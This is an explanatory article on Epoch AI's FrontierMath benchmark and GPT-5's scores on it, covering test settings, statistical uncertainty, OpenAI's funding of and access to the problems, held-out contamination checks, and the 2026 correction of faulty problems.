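# GPT-5's score on FrontierMath: what Epoch AI measured in 2025 and what it showed

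## What FrontierMath tests, and the scores before GPT-5

In August 2025 the research group Epoch AI reported that GPT-5, a language model OpenAI had just released, solved about 25% of the main part of FrontierMath, a private set of very hard mathematics problems. Epoch AI addressed errors in 42% of the problems in June 2026, according to its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, and its *GPT-5* page now lists the same model's score as 55%.

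A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks used to compare AI models. By late 2024, leading models scored above 90% on GSM-8K and MATH, two collections of school and competition problems, so the usual mathematics benchmarks could barely distinguish better models. Epoch AI built FrontierMath to be much harder. *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024), which announced the benchmark on 8 November 2024, describes hundreds of original problems created in collaboration with more than 60 mathematicians. The collaborators included professors, winners of the Fields Medal (the best-known prize in mathematics) and people who write questions for the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading contest for secondary-school students. A typical problem takes a specialist hours, and some take days. OpenAI paid for the work and owns the 300 problems at its core, as Epoch AI explained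 in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*.

### Private problems, exact answers

Language models learn from enormous quantities of text, much of it from the web. If a problem and its solution are in that text, a model may reproduce the answer without being able to work it out, and nobody who reads the score can tell the difference. So the contributors had to write new problems, and Epoch AI keeps nearly all of them unpublished. According to Scientific American's *At Secret Math Meeting, Researchers Struggle to Outsmart AI*, the mathematicians who wrote the hardest problems also signed nondisclosure agreements and discussed their problems only over the messaging app Signal, because ordinary e-mail might end up in a model's training data. This secrecy means that outsiders can't examine the problems and judge for themselves how impressive a given percentage is.

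The first full version of FrontierMath (v1) had 350 problems, with 300 in a base set and 50 in a harder extra set. Epoch AI published ten of the base problems and two of the harder ones as samples. It explained in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* that it computes scores on the remaining 290 and 48 unless it says otherwise.

Every problem has one exact answer, often a whole number and sometimes a matrix or an algebraic expression. A model submits a short piece of Python code that returns its answer, and a program checks it against the known solution. A correct answer earns one point and anything else earns none. This makes grading fast and independent of human opinion. Mathematicians mostly care about proofs, but the model never has to prove anything, because a program can't easily grade a proof written in ordinary prose.

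FrontierMath grades only the final answer, so its designers had to guard against lucky guesses. They told contributors to make problems "guessproof", with answers so large or complicated that someone who skipped the mathematics would have less than a 1% chance of guessing them, and reviewers checked each problem for shortcuts. One of the public problems, as Epoch AI first published it, had the twelve-digit answer 281718171540. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) relies on the same property, which lets researchers run a model on a problem dozens of times without worrying that lucky guesses will add up.

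A model might still reach the right answer through an educated guess, for example by computing a few small cases, spotting a pattern and extending it. In a Lean community (2025) discussion among users of the proof-checking software Lean, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard passed on his colleague Daniel Litt's observation that it can be much easier to guess the answer to a hard "what is this number" question than to prove the guess correct. Such a guess takes some mathematical skill and is marked correct, but a referee would not accept it as a proof.

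One of the public sample problems concerns a conjecture of the mathematician Emil Artin about prime numbers. When the successive powers of 2 are divided by the prime 7, the remainders are 2, 4, 1 and then repeat, so 2 has "order" 3. For powers of 3, the remainders are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5, 1 before they repeat, so 3 has order 6. Apart from a technical refinement, the task is to find, to six decimal places, the share of all primes for which the order of 2 is larger than the order of 3. A short program that tries ten million primes would give perhaps three of those decimals. Finding the rest requires theory, and a nearly correct answer scores zero.

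### The tiers

Epoch AI sorts the problems by difficulty. In v1, Tier 1 (roughly undergraduate level) made up 20% of the base set, Tier 2 (graduate level) 40%, and Tier 3 (early research level) the other 40%. That comes to about 60, 120 and 120 problems. The 50 extra problems form Tier 4, which Epoch AI scores separately. The labels are loose, as Epoch AI's current page, *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, describes the top of the base set as exploratory problems suitable for an advanced graduate student and reserves "research-level" for Tier 4.

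The benchmark's announcement quoted two Fields medallists, Terence Tao and Timothy Gowers, who had looked at research-level problems. Tao expected that in the near term, short of finding a real expert in the area, the only way to solve such problems would be to pair something like a graduate student with an AI and a lot of algebra software. Gowers thought they looked to be "at a different level of difficulty from IMO problems". But Epoch AI grades a fifth of the base set as undergraduate material, so a model can score a fair number of points before it reaches the kind of problem Tao and Gowers described.

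### From under 2% to 19%

When FrontierMath launched, Besiroglu and colleagues tested six leading models on it, including OpenAI's o1-preview and GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. The models had plenty of time and could write and run Python code, but none solved more than 2% of the problems.

In December 2024, OpenAI demonstrated a new model, o3, and said it scored just over 25% on FrontierMath (Fortune, 2025). Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said on the livestream that o3 reached this score "in aggressive test-time compute settings", which means that OpenAI let it use an unusually large amount of computing to answer. The following month, OpenAI (2025) released a smaller model, o3-mini, and reported that at "high" reasoning effort, which makes the model think longer, it solved over 32% of the problems on the first attempt when prompted to use a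 Python tool. OpenAI called the numbers provisional.

Epoch AI's own tests gave far lower scores, including 11% for o3-mini (high). On 18 April 2025, Epoch published scores of about 10% for the released version of o3 and between 15% and 19% for the newer o4-mini (Crouse, 2025, *OpenAI’s o3*). The 19% was for o4-mini at medium effort.

| Date | Model | Tester | Score | Problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
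| Nov 2024 | Six models | Epoch AI | Under 2% | October 2024 version |
| Dec 2024 | o3, prerelease | OpenAI | Just over 25% | 180 |
| Jan 2025 | o3-mini (high), with Python | OpenAI | Over 32% | 180 |
| Early 2025 | o3-mini (high) | Epoch AI | 11% | 290 |
| Apr 2025 | o3, as released | Epoch AI | About 10% | 290 |
| Apr 2025 | o4-mini (medium) | Epoch AI | 19% | 290 |

### Why the scores do not line up

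The models' abilities did not follow the pattern that the table's scores form in order of date, which is a jump to 32%, a sharp drop, and then a slow recovery.

Epoch AI has offered three possible reasons for the gap between its results and OpenAI's. OpenAI may have used a more powerful scaffold, the software around a model that sets its prompt, tools and limits. It may also have used more computing power on each problem. The third possible reason is that the two tested different sets of problems. OpenAI used a November 2024 version with 180 problems, while Epoch AI used the 290 private problems of February 2025.

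If the problems within each tier stayed about equally hard, the change of problems can explain only part of the difference in scores. The November version had 25% of its problems in Tier 1, 50% in Tier 2 and 25% in Tier 3, while the later version has a larger share in Tier 3, the hardest tier. Under that assumption, a model's expected score on the new mix is 0.8 times its old score plus 0.2 times its success rate on Tier 3. Even if o3 had solved no Tier 3 problems, its score would have dropped only from 25% to 20%, which is still twice what Epoch AI measured. OpenAI reported that o3-mini solved more than 28% of Tier 3 problems, which gives an expected score of about 31% on the new mix, compared with the 11% Epoch AI measured.

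The tier mix explains very little of the gap, most of which probably comes from how OpenAI ran its tests. Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, read the written reasoning from the high-scoring o3-mini run and found it extremely long, with the model repeatedly catching its own mistakes and backtracking. He was fairly sure that the public could not get that performance from the model. The o3 model itself also changed between December and April. OpenAI said it had tuned the released version for speed, according to Gülen (2025), *OpenAI’s o3 claimed 25%, independent test says “try 10”*. People remembered the 25% score, although OpenAI's December chart also included a lower score for o3, at or below 10%.

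OpenAI's numbers may well be a fair account of what the company could get from its models with a large budget, but they are a poor guide to what a customer could get. They are an even worse baseline for GPT-5, because its 25% came from Epoch AI's test. That score happens to match OpenAI's o3 figure almost exactly, so comparing the two would make it look as if OpenAI had made no progress in eight months.

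The launch scores aren't fully comparable with the later ones either, because Epoch AI used different code and an earlier version of the problems for them. This matters less, however, because a model that fails on 98% of a test is weak under any reasonable setup. The safest comparison is among Epoch AI's own runs in 2025, in which o3 scored about 10%, o3-mini 11% and o4-mini 19%, followed by GPT-5. With 290 problems, a score near 10% has a standard error of about two percentage points (the typical amount by which it would move with another sample of similar problems), so the one-point difference between o3 and o3-mini is noise. The increase to o4-mini's score is too large to explain that way. By September 2025 GPT-5 led with 24.83%, or 72 of the 290 problems, ahead of o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and o3, in the ranking that *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under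 Minimal Formalism* (2026) took from Epoch AI's data.

### Eight human teams

To compare these scores with human performance, Epoch AI held a competition at MIT in 2025. About forty exceptional undergraduates and specialists with graduate training took part, in eight teams of four or five. Each team had 4.5 hours for 23 problems. Participants could search the internet and write code, but they could not use generative AI or consult anyone outside their team.

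The organisers wanted to compare reasoning more than knowledge, because a language model's training data covers every branch of mathematics, which is more than any person can study. They therefore picked seven general problems that a good undergraduate could solve and sixteen advanced ones in topology, algebraic geometry, combinatorics and number theory, the fields their specialists knew. Advanced problems counted double towards the prizes, which went up to $1,000.

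The human teams each solved between 13% and 26% of the problems, with an average of 19%. Together, they solved eight different problems (35%). The model in the comparison, o4-mini (medium), solved five (22%), all of which at least one team also solved. It beat the average team by less than one problem.

The average is probably too low an estimate of human performance, since no team had specialists in all four advanced fields. The 35% figure gives people eight attempts at each problem and the model only one, so it is too generous. Epoch AI's own estimate of human performance in the competition falls between the two, at around 20–30%.

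Epoch AI then adjusted the competition results for difficulty to estimate a human baseline for the whole benchmark. Tier 3 problems made up 70% of the competition but only 40% of the base set, so the participants had faced a harder mix. Reweighting the results by tier raised the team average to about 30% and the share of problems solved by at least one team to 52%. Epoch AI based its estimate of a 30–50% human baseline on these two figures.

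Epoch AI acknowledged the main reason this estimate is shaky, which is that the same reweighting would give o4-mini about 37% on the full benchmark, when its measured score was 19%. The easier problems in the competition were probably easier than others of the same tier. Also, only three of the 23 problems came from Tier 2, and those three carry 40% of the weight in the adjusted figures. Nobody knows whether the method overstates human scores as much as it overstated o4-mini's. If it does, the human range falls to about 15–27%, and GPT-5's original 25% lies inside it instead of below it.

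The time limit, on the other hand, worked against the teams. A team that took the problems one at a time would have had under twelve minutes for each, and even if its members split the work, each problem got less than an hour of one person's time. Epoch AI expects these problems to take a specialist hours or days. The model took 5 to 20 minutes per problem, so the format suited it well, and the teams might have done much better with a week.

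## How Epoch AI ran GPT-5, and what it scored

In August 2025, Epoch AI tested GPT-5 with the scaffold it used for most models that year. GPT-5 got one attempt at each of the 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3, and every attempt followed the same steps.

### One attempt, from prompt to mark

Each attempt begins with a prompt that Epoch AI has published. The model may think out loud, run Python code and submit an answer when it is confident. Epoch AI advises it to make a high-level plan first, summarise the main findings now and then, and check the answer against the problem before submitting. The prompt ends with the problem and the type of answer required, such as a whole number.

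On the public problem about Artin's conjecture, for example, a model could derive a formula for the share of primes in question, then check it with a short program that counts such primes up to a few million. Each program can run for at most 30 seconds. The model receives only the program's printed output, and nothing carries over between programs, so each one must define everything it uses. Epoch AI provides libraries for symbolic algebra, graphs, finite fields and high-precision arithmetic, but GPT-5 had no web search.

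All this work counted against a budget of 100,000 tokens per problem, very roughly 75,000 English words, which covered both the text GPT-5 read and the text it wrote. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), a comparison of the settings used in many AI tests, lists the same budget for Epoch AI's FrontierMath runs in March, April and July 2025. At OpenAI's launch price of $10 per million output tokens, using the whole budget on all 290 problems would have cost about $290.

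Under the published prompt, a model that reaches 66% of its token budget has to submit an answer in its next message. At 100% the attempt ends, with or without an answer. This prompt has the larger budget Epoch AI adopted in November 2025. If the proportions were the same in August, GPT-5 had to answer once it reached 66,000 tokens.

The scaffold doesn't always force an answer in time. GPT‑5 can write up to 128,000 tokens in a single response, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025), so one long stretch of reasoning could take it past both limits before the scaffold can step in.

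The model submits a function called answer(), which can state the answer directly or compute it within 30 seconds. A model that uses the correct method but makes a mistake in the last line scores zero, as does a model that submits nothing.

Models sometimes lose points for reasons that have little to do with mathematics. When Epoch AI staff tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think by hand, they decided to accept correct answers given in the wrong format, which raised its Tiers 1–3 score by eight problems, or about three percentage points, according to *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities*. In an early run of another Google model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Epoch AI marked 21 of the 290 problems wrong because the connection to the model kept failing.

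### 72 of 290

The usual formula for the standard error of a share p measured on n problems is √(p(1 − p)/n). GPT-5 solved 72 of 290 problems, or 24.83%, so the standard error is √(0.2483 × 0.7517 / 290), or about 2.5 percentage points. Two standard errors on either side give a range of roughly 20% to 30% for how GPT-5 would score on many similar problems.

Deep Think solved about half of the Tier 1 problems and a smaller share in each harder tier. Epoch AI saw the same pattern in GPT-5.

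OpenAI published its own FrontierMath score for GPT-5 on launch day, 7 August 2025. The model scored 26.3% at high reasoning effort and "with python tool only". OpenAI did not say which problems it used. A score of 26.3% doesn't correspond to a whole number of problems out of 290 (76 would be 26.2% and 77 would be 26.6%), so the company either used a different set or averaged several runs. Its score was only a point and a half above Epoch AI's, whereas their o3 scores had differed by about fifteen points. OpenAI's table also listed o3 at 15.8%, far below the company's figure from December 2024.

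### How the settings moved the score

GPT-5 has four levels of reasoning effort, from minimal to high, and medium is the default. Epoch AI published results for medium and high effort. AI World's *GPT-5 leads in key math reasoning benchmarks* (2025), written two days after the release, gave both scores as 0.248.

GPT-5 initially had the same score at medium and high effort because a bug in Epoch AI's evaluation software ran it at medium effort when staff selected high. Epoch AI later disclosed the bug. With the bug fixed, GPT-5 scored 27% at high effort, and its medium-effort score remained 25%.

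| Tester | Reasoning effort | Token budget | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, August 2025 | Medium | 100,000 | 25% |
| Epoch AI, bug fixed | High | 100,000 | 27% |
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Medium | 1,000,000 | 29% |
| OpenAI, August 2025 | High | Not stated | 26.3% |

The difference between 25% and 27% is about six problems. Chance alone could easily produce that, so one run at each setting isn't enough to show that high effort helped. Language models don't give the same answer every time, so two runs with identical settings solve somewhat different problems. In October 2025 Epoch AI ran GPT-5 on the benchmark 32 times. A single run solved 85 problems on average, and a pair of runs solved 101 between them, so each run in a pair solved about 16 problems that the other missed. If chance decides independently which run solves each of the 32 problems that only one run solved, the two scores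 will typically differ by the square root of 32, which is between five and six problems, or about two percentage points.

AIgazine, a news site that covered the bug, concluded that the two settings were "functionally tied" and that developers could save money by using medium. Both settings scored about 150 on Epoch AI's overall index, which combines many benchmarks. But a real advantage of two or three points on FrontierMath would be hard to detect in single runs, so the tie on that benchmark is only weak evidence that extra reasoning effort doesn't help with hard mathematics.

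The bug changes which setting the headline score describes more than it changes the score itself. The 25% is GPT-5's result at its default setting, medium effort. Epoch AI had also run o4-mini at medium effort, so the comparison with that model's 19% is fairer than it seemed in August.

Raising the token budget made a larger difference. With a million tokens per problem, GPT-5 at medium effort averaged 85 correct answers, 13 more than in the August run, and never ran out of tokens. But with the old budget, it had exceeded the limit on only 3% of the problems, or about nine. Solving all nine would account for only nine of the 13 additional correct answers, and GPT-5 probably wouldn't have solved them all, since the problems that take a model longest tend to be hard.

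Luck could account for part of the gap, but probably not all of it. A single run usually lands within about four problems of the model's average, by the same reasoning as for pairs of runs, so 72 would be a very low score for a model that averages 85. If the mislabelled "high" run was a separate run, its identical score makes bad luck even less likely.

Forced early answers are a more likely explanation for the four-point gain. If GPT-5 passed 66,000 tokens and then submitted a hasty answer, it would have stayed under the hard limit and would not be counted among the 3%. Epoch AI did not report how often this happened. GPT-5 may also have worked differently when the prompt allowed ten times as many tokens, for instance by trying a second approach before submitting. Most of the gain probably came from the larger token budget, but Epoch AI would have had to repeat the test many times at the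 old budget to be sure.

On 13 November 2025 Epoch AI made the larger budget standard because more and more models were exceeding the old one. It also reran some of the strongest recent models. The budget change alone may explain a difference of a few points between scores from before and after that date.

### Thirty-two attempts at every problem

Epoch AI did the 32 runs to find out how many problems GPT-5 could solve at all. A single run can't show this, because a model that solves a problem once in ten attempts will usually fail it in a single run. The runs totaled 9,280 attempts, and OpenAI donated the credits for them. Epoch AI intended to use high effort here too, but because of the bug, all 32 runs used medium.

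The results are in terms of pass@N, the share of problems the model solves at least once in N attempts.

| Attempts (N) | Problems solved at least once | pass@N | Gain from doubling N |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85 | 29% | – |
| 2 | 101 | 35% | 5.4 points |
| 4 | 114 | 39% | 4.5 points |
| 8 | 123 | 43% | 3.3 points |
| 16 | 130 | 45% | 2.1 points |
| 32 | 134 | 46% | 1.5 points |

In a typical run, GPT-5 solved 85 problems, or about 63% of the 134 it solved at least once in 32 attempts. Many of its failures were on problems it could solve, but not reliably.

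Each time the number of attempts doubled, GPT-5's pass@N rose by about one point less than it had the time before. Earlier studies of other benchmarks had suggested that pass@N grows in proportion to the logarithm of N. If so, each doubling would add the same number of points, and a model would solve everything with enough attempts. Epoch AI extrapolated GPT-5's shrinking gains, which gives half a point more at 64 attempts and nothing after that, and concluded that GPT-5 would probably level off below 50%. It acknowledged that, with only six data points, it couldn't rule out that the score would keep rising very slowly.

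As a check, Epoch AI picked ten problems at random from the 125 that no model had solved in any run, and gave GPT-5 another 100 attempts at each. It solved none of them. Ten problems is too small a sample to be conclusive. If 30 of the 125 had been solvable with 100 more attempts, a random ten would still have missed all 30 about one time in twenty. Thirty problems are a tenth of the benchmark. Epoch AI concluded only that there was no "gold mine" of problems that GPT-5 would solve with another hundred attempts.

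Some problems may need many more attempts. Epoch AI gives the example of a problem with ten steps, each of which the model gets right half the time. The model would get all ten right in one attempt out of 1,024, and it would need 709 attempts for an even chance of solving the problem. With the 132 attempts Epoch AI made at each of its ten problems, the chance is about 12%.

The ceiling also has a flaw that more attempts could not have revealed. If the answer key is wrong, a model that does the mathematics correctly will fail every time, and the problem will look impossible. Epoch AI now lists GPT-5 at 55% on the corrected problems, which is already above the supposed ceiling. The prompt and the million-token budget in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* are the same as in the last runs on the old version, so the most likely explanation is that errors in the test had made GPT-5's limit look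 lower than it was.

Epoch AI also pooled the 32 runs with 95 others it had from various models and scaffolds. Together, the runs solved 165 of the 290 problems, or 57%. GPT-5 solved only one problem that nothing else had solved. ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI system that can search the web, solved 14 such problems in only 16 runs. It was no better than GPT-5 on a single attempt, averaging 27%, but it solved 49% of the problems at least once across those runs. Epoch AI attributed this to web search, since some of the problems depend on adapting obscure results from the literature.

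Of the 165 problems, 140 were solved by at least two of the six groups into which Epoch AI sorted the runs, so the models were mostly good at the same things. Epoch AI then estimated how high the pooled figure could go if it kept repeating all the runs. It added 7 points for GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, based on their shrinking gains, and guessed another 6 for everything else, for a total of 70%.

### Tier 4

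GPT-5 solved at most four of the 48 private Tier 4 problems, or 8%, in its first run, because Deep Think later set a record with five. For a score of four out of 48, the standard error is 4 percentage points, and an exact calculation gives a 95% range of about 2% to 20%. Each problem is worth just over two percentage points, so one lucky guess or one slip can change the ranking of the leading models.

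GPT-5 at high effort scored 12.5%, or six problems, on a later leaderboard that AIgazine reported after OpenAI released GPT-5.2. By then Epoch AI had raised the token budget and fixed the bug. Either change could have raised the score, but so could chance, because the improvement may be two problems.

GPT-5 Pro is a more expensive version of GPT-5. It thinks for longer and uses what OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) calls "parallel test-time compute", meaning it does several pieces of reasoning at the same time. When Epoch AI first wanted to test it, outside software could not connect to it, so staff entered the problems into the ChatGPT website with a short prompt and graded the answers by hand. GPT-5 Pro could run code there and, unlike GPT-5 on the standard scaffold, could also search the web. Epoch AI considers web search fair because the problems are unpublished and mathematicians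 look things up too.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro solved six of the 48 problems (13%) in that run. OpenAI then let outside software use the model, and Epoch AI repeated the test on its usual scaffold, where GPT-5 Pro again solved six. It solved four problems in both runs, so its combined total was eight (17%). The 13% score was a record, but it beat Deep Think's by only one problem, and Epoch AI noted that the difference was not statistically significant. In both runs, GPT-5 Pro solved one problem that no other model had solved.

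In January 2026 Epoch AI found a fault in the program that graded one Tier 4 problem. GPT-5 Pro had answered that problem correctly, so its score on the standard scaffold should rise to seven of 48, or about 15%.

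## Checking the score: OpenAI's access and the faulty problems

OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has most of the solutions, which could have made GPT-5's 25% score too high. Many of the problems were also faulty, which made the score too low. Outsiders can't inspect OpenAI's training data or the problems, but they can roughly estimate both effects from the published numbers, and the faulty problems seem to have mattered much more.

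### How OpenAI's role became public

Epoch AI did not mention OpenAI when it announced FrontierMath in November 2024. It later explained that its contract required OpenAI's permission to disclose the company's involvement, and that it asked for permission before the announcement but got it only ahead of o3's unveiling. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, Epoch AI added a line to its paper on 20 December, the day OpenAI presented o3, thanking the company for its "support in creating the benchmark". Epoch AI did not yet disclose that OpenAI owned the problems or had access to the solutions.

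In January 2025 a contractor for Epoch AI complained on the web forum LessWrong that the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about OpenAI's involvement, and that most of them had believed only Epoch AI would use their work. Fortune reported that Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch AI's associate director, apologised and said the contract had kept the organisation from disclosing OpenAI's funding earlier.

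Epoch AI then published the main terms of its contract with OpenAI. OpenAI had commissioned the 300 base problems and owned them. Epoch AI could test any company's models on them and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to show the problems or answers to anyone else. Under the contract, Epoch AI had always been free to tell contributors that an AI company was paying for the work, but many of them hadn't known this. OpenAI had also agreed, but only verbally, not to train its models on the material.

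### Training, steering and candour

Critics worried most that OpenAI would train a model on the solutions, which would let it repeat answers without doing the mathematics. Epoch AI replied that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to do this. Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, added that he believed OpenAI's account of its o3 score, but The Decoder quotes him as saying that Epoch AI couldn't vouch for the score until it had run its own test. Outsiders can't check whether OpenAI kept the agreement, and a written one would not have been much easier to check. A company can also train on a solution by accident if someone copies it into a larger collection of text. But GPT-5 can't have memorised every solution OpenAI has, because it would then have scored at least 82%.

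OpenAI could also benefit from the problems without training on them. It could test many experimental models on FrontierMath and keep whichever changes raised the score. The verbal agreement, as Epoch AI described it, covers only training. Nat McAleese of OpenAI said publicly that the company had not used FrontierMath data to guide the development of o1 or o3. That is easy to believe of o3, since OpenAI had received the problems only a few months before announcing it. But his statement doesn't cover GPT-5, which came out eight months after that announcement.

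This kind of steering would probably favour changes that help with hard short-answer problems in general. GPT-5's score would then be a fair measure of how well it solves such problems, but would overstate its overall mathematical ability.

The third complaint was that Epoch AI had misled its contributors, some of whom might have refused to help an AI company. Besiroglu conceded the point, and Epoch AI promised to tell future contributors about funding and data access before they take part. Epoch AI also says that its staff disagree about whether advancing AI is good for the world, and that many of its projects may advance it. None of this affects whether the 25% score is correct, but it gives readers a reason to ask whether Epoch AI would publish results its sponsor dislikes. It had published such a result by April 2025, when it measured o3's score at about 10% after OpenAI had advertised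 25%.

### The held-out problems

Epoch AI withholds some solutions from OpenAI to make an independent check possible. The table gives the numbers from Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* for the private problems in v1.

| Private set (v1) | Problems | OpenAI has the problem | OpenAI has the solution | Held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 290 | 290 | 237 | 53 |
| Tier 4 | 48 | 28 | 28 | 20 |

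If access to solutions helps a model, it should do better on the problems whose solutions OpenAI has than on the held-out ones. Tier 4 is the better test of this, because OpenAI never received the text of the held-out problems. In Tiers 1–3, OpenAI has the text of all 290 problems and could in principle have paid mathematicians to solve the 53 whose solutions it wasn't given.

Epoch AI has published both figures for GPT-5.4 Pro, a later OpenAI model. It solved 52% of the 237 problems and 42% of the 53. The standard error of the gap combines the uncertainty of the two scores:

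√(0.52 × 0.48 / 237 + 0.42 × 0.58 / 53) ≈ 0.075

The 10-point gap is therefore about 1.3 standard errors. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, almost one time in five. Epoch AI said the gap was not statistically significant.

The two groups may also differ in difficulty. Roger Montti of Search Engine Journal reported that Glazer said Epoch AI was choosing the held-out problems at random from a larger set it was about to add to FrontierMath. They would therefore be a fair sample of the new problems, but not necessarily of the whole benchmark. FrontierMath grew from 180 base problems in November 2024 to 300 in February 2025, and the share in Tier 3 rose from 25% to 40%. If Epoch AI kept all the old problems, about 75 of the 120 new ones were in Tier 3. A random sample of the new problems would then be about 62% Tier 3, compared with 35% for the rest of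 the benchmark.

That difference could explain most of GPT-5.4 Pro's gap. A model that solved 60% of the problems in Tiers 1 and 2 and 35% of those in Tier 3 would score 50% overall, as GPT-5.4 Pro did. Even with no help from the solutions, it would solve about 51% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI has and 44% of the held-out ones, a gap of 7 points.

Epoch AI does not appear to have published the same split for GPT-5 itself. In a footnote to its Deep Think evaluation, written after GPT-5 came out, Epoch AI reports no statistically significant difference between the two groups of problems for OpenAI's models. With only 53 held-out problems, the test can detect only heavy cheating, although Glazer had promised, according to Montti, that it would be "airtight". For example, GPT-5 could have solved 9 of the 53 and 63 of the other 237, or 17% against 27%, and the gap would still have been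 only about 1.6 standard errors. In that case its overall score of 25% would have been about eight points too high.

Google's results are more reassuring. Like most developers, Google has only the twelve public problems, not the solutions OpenAI had, yet its Deep Think scored 29% on Tiers 1–3, the same as GPT-5's average with its larger token budget. The comparison is loose because Deep Think could search the web and Epoch AI staff graded it by hand.

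OpenAI's models have done better on the held-out problems in Tier 4. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* gives the figures for GPT-5.2 Pro, and Epoch AI published the figures for GPT-5 Pro when it first tested that model.

| Model | Solved of the 28 OpenAI has | Solved of the 20 held out |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro, two runs combined | 3 (11%) | 5 (25%) |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 5 (18%) | 10 (50%) |
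| GPT-5.4 Pro | 7 (25%) | 11 (55%) |

After the GPT-5.2 Pro run, Epoch AI concluded that there was "no evidence of over-fitting". The three rows are weaker evidence than they seem, because these models largely solve the same problems. GPT-5.2 Pro, for instance, solved 11 of the 13 problems that any earlier model had solved. The held-out problems in Tier 4 may also be easier than the others, which could hide a real advantage from access. Running a Google or Anthropic model on the same two groups would help settle this, since OpenAI's access could not explain any gap in that model's scores.

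So the access may have added a few points to GPT-5's score, but nothing in these results suggests that it did.

### Errors in 42% of the problems

When Epoch AI released FrontierMath, it estimated that 7% of the problems had errors. In October 2025 it knew of uncorrected errors in only 2%, but it assumed a 10% error rate to be cautious.

Epoch AI staff found more faults in January 2026. Besides the Tier 4 problem with the broken grading program, another had a mistake in its statement. Staff had also misstated one of the public problems. Epoch AI noted that several models had correctly answered the question as written, which wasn't the one the author had meant to ask.

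On 11 May 2026 Epoch AI announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that it believed most of the flags were valid. After humans reviewed the results, it released v2 on 12 June. Epoch AI corrected 123 problems and removed five in Tiers 1–3, and corrected 12 and removed seven in Tier 4. In total, 147 of the 350 problems were corrected or removed, or 42%, six times the original estimate.

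Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the errors as "small but critical". A missing condition or a slip in the last step of a solution is enough to change the answer, and FrontierMath gives no partial credit. Such errors are hard to notice while models fail most of the problems anyway, and checking by hand is slow. Because the problems were secret, Epoch AI could not let outside mathematicians read them freely, so it missed the corrections that users of a public benchmark send in.

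GPT-5's August score had a standard error of 2.5 points, but that figure reflects only the uncertainty from which problems happened to be in the test, and it assumes that every answer key is right.

### What GPT-5 scores on sound problems

A simple model can roughly estimate how much the errors lowered GPT-5's score. Epoch AI corrected or removed 128 of the 300 problems in Tiers 1–3, or 43%. If nobody could score a point on these, and the other 57% were sound, then GPT-5's score on the sound problems is its overall score divided by 0.57.

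| GPT-5's run on v1 | Overall score | Implied score on sound problems |
|---|---|---|
| Medium effort, 100,000 tokens | 25% | 44% |
| High effort, 100,000 tokens | 27% | 47% |
| Medium effort, 1,000,000 tokens | 29% | 51% |

Epoch AI now lists GPT-5 at 55% on the corrected Tiers 1–3, with a standard error of about 3 points. It doesn't list the reasoning effort with the score. The predicted score is 54% if the new run used high effort, high effort adds the same two points with the larger token budget as it did with the smaller one, and the corrected problems are about as hard as those that never had errors. Under those assumptions, the errors can account for nearly all of the rise.

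The same calculation works for Tier 4, where 19 of 50 problems needed correction or removal. On v1, GPT-5 solved six of 48 problems (12.5%) at high effort, which implies 20% on the sound problems. It now scores 22%, with nine of the 41 remaining private problems solved. With so few problems, the standard error is over 6 points, so the close match is partly luck.

But it is probably too harsh on the old benchmark to assume that no model could score on a faulty problem. Some errors must have left a correct answer possible, for instance when the wording was ambiguous and a model happened to read it as the author intended. By October 2025, AI models had between them solved 165 of the 290 private problems. If 43% of the problems were impossible to score on, only about 166 could be solved at all. It is more likely that the models had scored on some faulty problems than that they had solved almost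 every sound one.

Even so, the calculation changes how to read the ceiling Epoch AI found when it ran GPT-5 32 times. GPT-5 solved 134 problems at least once, which is 46% of the full set but 81% of 166 sound problems. Its gains from extra attempts may have shrunk largely because it was running out of problems with a correct answer key.

The faulty problems also affect how to interpret Epoch AI's follow-up test, which consisted of a hundred more attempts at each of ten of the 125 unsolved problems. If about 124 problems were unwinnable and the models had rarely scored on them, most of those 125 were faulty. The thousand extra failures would then be stronger evidence of errors in the answer keys than of GPT-5's limits.

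Comparisons between models are more reliable than the scores themselves, because every model was tested on the same faulty problems. Epoch AI found that the models ranked similarly on v2, though all of them scored higher. GPT-5's lead over o4-mini in 2025 was therefore probably real, although both scores were too low.

It would be unfair to compare GPT-5's corrected score of 55% with the human baseline of 30–50%, which nobody has corrected. The eight human teams in Epoch AI's competition also worked on problems from before the audit. If errors were as common among their 23 problems as in the whole base set, about ten were faulty, and the teams' scores were too low as well.

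### What the corrections suggest about memorisation

The audit also offers a second way to look for memorised answers. If the answer key for a problem was wrong in v1, a model that had memorised the key would have gained the point at first and lost it once Epoch AI corrected the key. A model that did the mathematics correctly would have gained the point only after the correction.

GPT-5's score roughly doubled, as one would expect if the model had been doing the mathematics. The score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro also rose sharply, from about 10% to 25%, even though Google never had the solutions.

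This evidence is weaker than it may seem, because GPT-5 could have lost the points for ten memorised answers, gained ninety for answers it worked out itself, and still scored much higher overall. The argument also doesn't apply to problems whose original answer key was right, since a memorised answer to one of those earns the point in both versions.

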